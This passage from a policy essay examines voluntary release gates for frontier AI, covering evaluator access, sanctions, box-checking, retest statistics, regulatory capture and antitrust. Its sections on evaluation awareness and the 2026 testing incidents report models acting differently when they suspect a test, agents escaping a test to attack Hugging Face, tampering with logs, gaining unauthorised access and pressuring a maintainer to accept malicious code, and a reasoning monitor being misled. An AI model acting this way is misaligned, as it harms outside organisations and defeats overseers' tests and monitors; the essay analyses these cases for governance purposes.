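OpenAI's official cooperation with METR continued after the dismissals. The exercise against OpenAI's monitoring systems was published on 22 October, less than two weeks later. But an official exercise covers what the company has agreed to show. If employees now hesitate to mention problems informally, METR will hear about fewer of them, and outsiders will be unable to tell whether the number of problems has actually fallen.

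The law gives such employees limited protection. SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to people with authority inside the company, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator. Company practice may also differ from company policy. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

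In an agreement among developers, each company could promise not to punish staff for anything they tell an approved evaluator in confidence, and could release them from secrecy clauses for that purpose. The White House accord contains no such promise.

### What can happen to a company that breaks its word

Finding a breach changes little if the company faces no consequences. Several sanctions are possible without a new law, but few are ready to use against a company that ignores a release gate.

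| Sanction | Who imposes it | Available today |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Evaluators, journalists, staff, campaigners | Yes |
| Expulsion | An industry body | No body yet enforces a release gate |
| Loss of customers | Businesses, governments, the public | Yes, if they choose |
| Loss of insurance | Insurers | No agreement requires cover |
| Deception claim | Consumer-protection agencies, and in some cases investors | Yes, for sufficiently clear promises |
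| Retaliation | Rival developers, by dropping their own gates | Yes, but the public bears part of the cost |

Publicity is the quickest response to a broken promise and currently the most effective. It probably has the most effect on companies that recruit and sell partly on their reputation for care. Other companies seem able to tolerate bad publicity. For example, xAI's grade in the Institute's public index fell from D to F between the last two editions.

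Expulsion would hurt a company only if membership gave it something it could not easily do without. A company expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose the other members' warnings about threats. But excluding a careless developer from those warnings could make its models more dangerous. Expulsion would be a better threat if it came from a body whose approval customers or insurers insisted on.

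Customers could press companies to keep their promises by refusing to buy models that had not passed an agreed gate. Large buyers can do this more easily than the public because they can make it a contract condition and ask for evidence. But large buyers may also want fewer limits. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result.

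Insurers have a more consistent interest in safety, because they pay for accidents. They could charge more for a model that had skipped a gate, or refuse to cover it, much as insurers of nuclear plants take account of safety. This would work best for harms that are common enough to price. Insurers have little experience to use in pricing a catastrophe caused by AI, and they would cap their payments well below the damage.

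Deception claims have the firmest legal basis. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC has long treated a broken privacy policy as deception. It could make the same argument about a safety framework if the company's promise was clear, false, and likely to matter to customers. Investors might also sue over false statements. FTC enforcement can be slow. The agency accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises and settled without a fine. It imposed a $5 billion penalty in 2019, after finding that Facebook had violated the settlement.

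The threat also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A company can be caught breaking a promise never to release a model above a stated test score, but it is almost impossible to catch one breaking the Seoul signatories' promise to take outside evaluations into account "as appropriate". Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilling them, which would help evaluators and regulators. Companies are unlikely to make such precise commitments individually, because the first to do so would take on a legal risk that its rivals avoid.

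## How release gates turn into box-checking

Box-checking means following a procedure to the letter without reducing the risk it is meant to reduce, so a company can keep its promises and still release a dangerous model. This can happen without cheating, where a company breaks a rule and hides it, or regulatory capture, where a company bends the rules in its own favour. Staff may run the agreed tests carefully, report the results honestly and believe the model is safe, even though a dangerous model would also have passed.

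A gate therefore reduces risk only if dangerous models fail it more often than safe ones and a failure changes what the company does.

### Why sincere organisations drift into ritual

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt rules, departments and reviews partly because investors, courts and the public expect them. An organisation without them looks negligent even if it works well. When the formal rules fit the daily work badly, as they often do, the organisation keeps them on paper, lets staff do the work as they see fit, and avoids inspections that would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and expected it mostly where outsiders find it hard to judge results. It doesn't require anyone to lie, since everyone can assume that colleagues are doing their jobs properly.

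Decoupling is likely in AI safety because customers can easily see that a company has published a system card, but not whether the model is safe.

*The Audit Society*, by the accounting scholar Michael Power, traces the spread of auditing since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. Power observed that auditors of a complex organisation often examine its control systems rather than the underlying work. The White House accord calls for this kind of audit. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, and others have criticised Power's larger picture of a whole society organised around auditing, but his point about control systems doesn't depend on it.

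These theories do not show that release gates must fail. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly, and they noted that committed staff often make things work behind the formal structure. A safety team might do good work that has little to do with the official procedure. Outsiders would then be relying on the team rather than the gate, which would add nothing if the team left.

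### Vague thresholds, familiar tests and long documents

Most thresholds in safety frameworks are phrases, such as "significantly help", so somebody has to judge whether a set of test scores meets them. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological weapons. It had plenty of evidence, including research exercises in which expert teams used the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

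Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. He called such judgements "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. One exception was automated AI research, where he thought Anthropic should have declared a threshold crossed. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9.

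Without a fixed number, a company tends to compare each model with the last one. The figure rose from 8.4 to 15 days, a factor of about 1.8. Three more increases by the same factor, which Anthropic has already accepted once, would bring it to about 85 days.

Companies can also choose tests that their models will pass. A cynical company would do this on purpose, but others may do it because their developers prefer tests they already know how to run and score. Tests that keep delaying products also draw more internal complaints than tests that never do. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

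A developer that grades itself has to interpret ambiguous results about a product it wants to sell. An outside reviewer who sees only the developer's own account is only a limited check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the August risk report alone, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in this position can find a bad inference, but they are unlikely to notice a test that the company never ran.

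Documentation can grow without affecting any decision. Meyer and Rowan gave the example of economic analyses that help a plan look prudent to investors, even if nobody reads or believes them, and give managers a defence if the plan fails. A system card could serve the same purpose. Mowshowitz's commentary on the Mythos 5.2 card has 37 sections. But he could object to Anthropic's judgement only because the company had published so much, so shorter cards would be a poor remedy. It would help more if companies stated beside each result what score would have delayed the release.

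### Testing again until the model passes

Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, so the model has a 10% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the developer may try again after each failure, the test must catch the model every time to keep it out. Over five independent attempts, the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the model has about a 41% chance of getting through.

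The last column of the table shows how much less an outsider can then learn from a pass. It assumes that one in five models entering testing is dangerous and that a safe model passes any single attempt 95% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a dangerous model gets through | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 19% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 9% |
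| 10 | 65% | 14% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the test always misses a certain flaw, a model with that flaw passes the first time, and repeating the test makes no difference. If the developer adjusts the model between attempts just to pass the test, the true figures could be worse than those in the table, whereas fixing the underlying problem makes them better.

A developer can also get repeated attempts without asking for a retest. If it tests ten versions of a model during training and releases one that passes, it has effectively had up to ten attempts. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well have been safer, but an outsider could not rule out luck without knowing how many versions OpenAI had tested in between.

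Most of the problem goes away if a model that fails once must then pass three times in a row, with no further chances. A dangerous model then gets through about 10.1% of the time, hardly more often than with a single attempt. A safe model still gets through 99.3% of the time, so the rule adds little burden for an honest developer beyond the extra testing.

### Models that suspect a test

All these figures depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use, which is becoming harder to assume. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for several companies before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of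 the properties that oversight relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Anthropic tries to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does, which is more worrying than the suspicion alone. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores how closely any awareness of a test connects to a concrete choice. The score was high enough to indicate such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

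These numbers come from the system card, as cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know the audit results may be off but cannot correct them.

The effect could be large. If a dangerous model recognises the test in half of all runs and behaves perfectly in those, the test's catch rate falls from 90% to 45%. Given five attempts, the model would then pass at least once in 98% of cases. If it recognised the test every time, repeating the test would never catch it.

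Evaluators themselves are worried about this. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warned that test awareness was increasingly affecting evaluations for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo, which runs such evaluations, asked for access to models' internal workings as well as their answers. That would help, but the Mythos 5.2 figures show that a company can have such access and still not know how test awareness affected its results.

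### The testing incidents of 2026

A deployment gate applies when a company is about to widen access to a model. In 2026, several models reached outside systems before that point, during testing.

The largest case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. An independent review found that roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype "not intended for release". A gate on deployment would therefore not have applied to it.

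The tests were part of the release process. OpenAI runs such evaluations partly to decide what safeguards a deployed model needs, and it ran these with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The company therefore caused the harm while collecting the kind of evidence a release gate requires.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant those signs were. Staff blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the evaluations. Within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face. The staff's response was normal for a security incident and apparently sincere, but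 it fixed the damaged system without dealing with what the agents were doing.

METR and Redwood Research found that the agents also tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A release gate that relies on test records needs some protection against such tampering.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left them connected. Anthropic's first search missed one incident from January, which the company found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

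All four happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Anthropic therefore probably already had records of what Claude Mythos 5 had done when it released the model to selected partners in June, but nobody had noticed. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic's first reading of the incidents was also too lenient. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic corrected itself in public, which counts in its favour, but a release decision made in July would have rested on the wrong interpretation.

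Outside testers had trouble too. UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it pressured a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but calls the incident serious.

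The public versions may still have been safe to release. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. The release gate may have been adequate for customers, but it did not protect the organisations that the models attacked during testing.

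It is hard to tell from the follow-up tests whether the problem is getting better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A company that accepted the lower figure as evidence of safety at a release gate would be assuming that the improvement came from training.

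Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suggest a more cautious rule in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which would prevent such a mention from excusing a failed test.

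### Ways to keep a gate meaningful

One reply from supporters of release gates is to replace the checklist with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to say what could go wrong and why the evidence rules it out, so a missing step is easier to see. Anthropic took roughly this approach in its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which sets out a threat model, specific pathways to harm and the evidence on each. Three days after publication, the company corrected the report to say that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system, a detail that a checklist entry reading "monitoring tested" would have hidden.

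METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report on automated research is further evidence that outsiders can find the weak points in an argument once it is written down. But a safety case can become just another long document if nobody has the power to reject it. It can also cover only the dangers its developer has thought of, and Anthropic had not anticipated the situation that led to its worst incident.

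Letting outsiders choose the tests addresses that problem more directly. UK AISI ran its own exercise and saw behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from its pre-release audits. Developers also find it harder to tune a model to tests they have not seen. But outsiders make mistakes too. A single outside partner built all four evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems, and UK AISI's own test affected real people. Anyone who chooses the tests therefore also has to meet security standards, and Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

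Before seeing any results, companies could also register their thresholds by publishing the tests, the passing scores and the number of attempts allowed. Medical journals began requiring advance registration of clinical trials in 2005, partly because researchers could otherwise report whichever outcome looked best. Frontier AI developers have hardly tried registration, so the case for it rests mostly on the fact that repeated attempts raise the chance of passing, and on disputes like the one over Mythos 5.2. Registration would make retests visible and stop a threshold from drifting upwards with each model.

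However, a registered threshold can quickly become outdated, and a company might ignore an alarming finding because it was not on the list. The rule should probably allow an unexpected finding to delay a release but not to excuse a failed test.

The events of 2026 most directly support the fourth proposal, a gate on internal use, because no other kind of gate would have applied to the OpenAI prototype. OpenAI has since adopted stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's lifecycle, more isolated test environments, and tighter limits on internet access. Outsiders can contribute to such a gate. UK AISI, for example, has tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in simulations of work inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

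A single internal check would not be enough, because Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared during monitored use, after the model had passed Anthropic's internal gate. Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. It also found that a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Embedded evaluators could check whether staff act on what the monitors catch.

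An internal gate also has to come before the riskiest tests, when the company knows least about the model. The company can't require proof of safety at that stage, but it can check whether the test environment would contain the model if it turned out to be dangerous, and whether someone with the authority to stop the test is watching.

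## Whether incumbents would write the rules for themselves

Companies that write the rules for their own industry can write them to suit themselves. Critics of the AI companies call this regulatory capture, a term they use for two opposite fears. Some expect the leading companies to set gates so demanding that smaller rivals cannot pass them, while others expect gates so lenient that the leading companies never have to hold back a model.

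### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought that an industry with enough political power would ask the government to keep out new competitors rather than ask for a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every newcomer. Railways were one of his examples. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

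Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A ProMarket assessment fifty years later lists five core weaknesses in the article, starting with overclaiming. Stigler also inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it, which is weak evidence because almost every rule benefits somebody.

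Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
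3. Show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to prove that an industry captured its regulator, and few cases meet the standard. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was created in 1938 and by 1971 had not let in a single new major airline. Even there, they find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive.

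They accept that such a strict test will miss some real cases. It probably misses more in AI policy, where companies and officials often talk in private. The test is still a good guide to what a critic can claim has happened, but people designing a new institution can take precautions without evidence that meets it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish the two kinds of capture that people fear in AI. Entry-barrier capture produces rules that keep competitors out, while corrosive capture weakens rules that cost the industry money. Either kind can be weak, meaning the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation. Proof of capture is therefore not enough to justify abolishing the rules.

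### Rules that begin with the industry

"Capture" suggests that somebody has taken over a regulator meant to serve the public. Companies that write their own code control it from the start, which makes the second step of the test difficult. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to identify the public interest is through the statutes Congress has passed. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so a critic needs another baseline.

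A fair baseline for judging an industry code is the law that would have passed if the companies had offered nothing, since almost any code looks good compared with no rules. Nobody knows what that law would have contained, but the model of firms forestalling regulation by Maxwell and colleagues explains why it might have been stricter than the code.

A purely private code is therefore better described as weak or self-serving than as captured. "Captured" starts to fit when the code gains public force, for instance when legislators copy it, as California did with the companies' safety frameworks, or when a government accepts it in place of a law. Görgen (2026) argues in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the White House accord made self-regulation state policy. That seems premature, since no law is based on the accord and Congress has kept writing bills.

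Private codes also lack two protections that Stigler noticed in public regulation. The first is that small firms have more influence in politics than their size would give them in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. The second is that powerful outsiders gain a say in the industry's decisions through the political process. A standards body founded by three of the largest AI developers would lack both protections unless its founders chose to include them.

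### How companies could shape a gate

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence in the United States. The experts included congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Each saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most.

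| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about rules that were too weak or no rules at all, and only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors. The sample was small and not random, and the counts reflect what experts worried about rather than how much influence each channel had. The interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI, so they are better evidence about the channels than about today's proposals.

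Several experts said that companies set the agenda through their own safety policies, including Anthropic's first framework and the 2023 White House commitments. Companies may have set the agenda again in 2026. In June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). By September the three companies were discussing a standards body. *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* (The Information) reports that the talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after his essay (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

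Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private. Austin cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. The companies' proposals do not include such a pause.

But the companies do not all want the same thing. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. Altman has even told governments not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*).

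Expertise gives incumbents a second way to influence the rules. Lawmakers who know little about AI turn to those who know more, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that these are often dominant companies with an interest in the answer. Governments could hire their own experts, but private employers pay more. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel warns that this gap could lead to "informational capture", in which officials understand the technology only as companies describe it. This can happen without anyone lying, because an official who has seen only one company's tests will tend to think of safety as whatever those tests measure.

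Companies can also write tests that suit their own models. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices. They would then spend little more to comply, while their competitors would have to catch up.

The common jailbreak scale that Anthropic and other large companies are drafting shows how incumbents could write rules that favour themselves without any bad intent. The scale considers how easily an attacker can use a jailbreak and how much capability the jailbreak unlocks. A model with downloadable weights would do badly on the first measure, because anyone can strip out its safeguards, while the second favours weaker models. The companies drafting the scale mostly make their money from hosted models, and how much they count each measure could decide whether a modest open model passes.

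Critics most often mention cost as the way the rules would favor incumbents. Suppose the staff, tests and audits for a release gate cost $20 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million, and the smaller company might have to close.

Other industries have had this problem. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large drug companies cope with approval costs far better than small ones, and that the bank rules of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. A rule that reduces competition can still make people safer, and Peltzman does not conclude that such rules are bad on balance.

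Delay can hurt a small company more than fees do. A leading developer can keep selling its previous model while the new one waits at a gate, but a start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $30 million in a three-month wait, even if the tests are free.

### The charges against the leading companies

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincere. He argues that this sincerity does not help much, because Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Under the proposals, the government would require everyone to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked to slow it down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone taking the company public. Karpf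 would rather see the FTC enforce the law more aggressively than let the industry design its own oversight.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn that much from people invested in the company are not independent. If they earn a fifth of it for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed. METR publicly expressed doubts about one of Anthropic's thresholds in November, which is some evidence against him. But the evaluators had been embedded for only a few weeks, and the temptation he describes would take years to have its effect.

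Others say that the safety warnings themselves serve the market leader. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, that a ten-person start-up could not staff a compliance department, and that limits on open models would push customers towards companies like Anthropic. There is suspicion on the left too. The New Republic pointed out that Amodei's June policy framework appeared as Anthropic neared a $1 trillion valuation.

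The charge can hold even if the warnings are sincere. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists" because bans on Sunday alcohol sales served the Baptists' principles and the bootleggers' profits. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, arguing that sincere campaigners can persuade lawmakers that controls are necessary and industry lobbyists can then shape those controls to serve their own interests. The critics think Amodei fills both roles.

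Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose from a badly designed gate. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that nearly every big AI company signed a letter supporting open models in July 2026, and that Anthropic was the one major exception. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that AI would become "just another piece of tech oligarchy control" if its users did not control it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open models widen access and strengthen competition. He later said he wanted rules that "leave room" for them while dealing with their particular risks.

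Nobody can recall released weights, so a stricter gate for them is reasonable if the model is dangerous, but that gate would also remove a cheap alternative to Anthropic's products. It would be easier to tell whether the gate served safety or self-interest if it began with a test of what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Weak models could then be released in any form, and only capable ones would require a decision about whether to make their weights public.

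In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, chief executive Aidan Gomez calls the leading companies' plans a cartel. He supports guardrails but does not want a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of them, he told The Canadian Press (*Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). His main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 US regulators officially recognised three rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Issuers paid the firms to grade them, and the firms later gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

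The rating-firm case is a good warning about approved AI evaluators but weaker evidence of regulatory capture. The regulator created the barrier to entry, and Gomez gives no evidence that the rating firms asked for it. Regulators had also admitted several other firms over the years, before mergers brought the number back to three.

The accusers have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, and Sacks is a technology investor. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* examined 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, and found that interest groups in the same process disagreed about whether it was captured, even when they defined capture the same way. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. Gomez may still be right, but one would expect a rival to object whether or not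 the leading companies were trying to exclude him.

### What the companies can say in reply

One reply is that compliance would add little to the cost of training a frontier model. An economist told Wei and colleagues that worries about regulatory moats make no sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A gate that cost $20 million to pass would add 2% to that.

This works for a company that trains its own frontier model, but not for one that adapts somebody else's, as Thinking Machines and Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, because the gate could cost more than the adaptation. Another expert in the study thought in 2024 that companies were not yet seeking barriers against competitors because they had not succeeded commercially. That reason no longer holds, since Kahn reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year.

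Amodei answers that rules can exempt small companies. He says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported apply only above a certain revenue, training cost or level of capability. California's SB 53, for example, applies many of its duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $20 million gate would cost a company at that threshold 4% of its revenue, a burden it could probably survive. The exemption deals with most of the fixed-cost objection, but a dangerous model from a small company would not have to pass the gate.

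Kahn adds that regulation and competition often coexist. San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000. A restaurant is much cheaper to open than an AI company, so the comparison shows only that safety rules do not always produce a monopoly.

Companies have also supported rules that could cost them money. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and Anthropic's would be among the first it examined. The company knows the risk, because a government order in June took its two newest models offline for almost three weeks. If it wanted only to keep out competitors, it would have safer ways to do so. Its support for mandatory testing is weaker evidence against self-interest since, as Karpf says, it already does the testing.

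The industry's history gives some reason to think incumbents would not write the rules for themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. It adds in a footnote that large companies have often used existing rules to their advantage instead.

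### Applying the test to the proposals of 2026

None of the main proposals meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements.

| Proposal | Measure of the public interest | Move away from it | Industry intent and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Polls favouring federal regulation | Unclear, as the president already preferred light rules | The companies signed it, but nobody has shown that they weakened it |
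| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | State laws already in force | Yes, if Congress passed it | Anthropic drafted it, but may have wanted uniform rules rather than weak ones |
| Government power to block models | The same polls | None visible | Anthropic campaigns for it and could gain from it |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled | None yet, as it has no rules | Three companies are planning it |

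The leaked draft comes closest to showing capture. It can be compared with the state laws it would have overridden, and a company's own text is good evidence of what the company did. But the draft is not law, and Anthropic has promised to revise the part about the states. If this was attempted capture, it was the corrosive kind, meaning an effort to weaken regulation. Most of the experts feared the same kind in 2024.

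There is less evidence that the companies are using the rules to shut out competitors. The White House accord binds only the six companies that signed it, so it imposes no costs on a start-up. Anthropic has an obvious motive to burden its rivals, but its critics have so far offered little evidence beyond that motive. Sacks also concludes from this suspicion that AI should have no regulatory agency at all, an inference that Carpenter and Moss warn against.

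The planned standards authority deserves the most suspicion because so much about it is still open. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were planning to go ahead without it and launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Going ahead without oversight would show an intent to write their own rules if the companies wanted to escape supervision, but the government may instead have declined to supervise them.

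The authority's first decisions will be better evidence than anyone's motives of whether its tests favor the founders. If the tests hold back a founder's model, it will be harder to argue that the founders wrote them for their own benefit. If they mostly hold back open models and small developers' products, and independent testers find those no more dangerous than what the founders sell, critics will have good evidence that the authority has moved away from the public interest. To prove intent, critics would still need the founders' drafts and correspondence, which a private body has no duty to publish.

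## What competition law allows rivals to agree

An agreed release gate is an agreement between competitors about when to sell their products. Such agreements are suspect under competition law, known to Americans as antitrust law, even when the companies mean well. In the United States, rivals can probably write a test together and share the results without much legal risk, but promising to hold back any model that fails is much riskier. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver, and within a week four chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic and three of its rivals over their leaders' public statements.

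### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, courts outright condemn agreements that fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, and the companies may not argue that theirs did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

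An agreement between rivals to delay products closely resembles an agreement to limit output. If the three largest carmakers agreed to launch no new models before 2030, a court would barely consider their reasons. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds the same problem with an agreement among AI developers to pause development, delay releases or limit capabilities.

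Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se. It applied the rule of reason instead, because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the limits on television games. Felstead notes that courts may also hold back from the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. AI companies could reasonably make that argument, since no court has judged a safety pact between AI developers. The reasoning in *NCAA* applies less well to them, because a company can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

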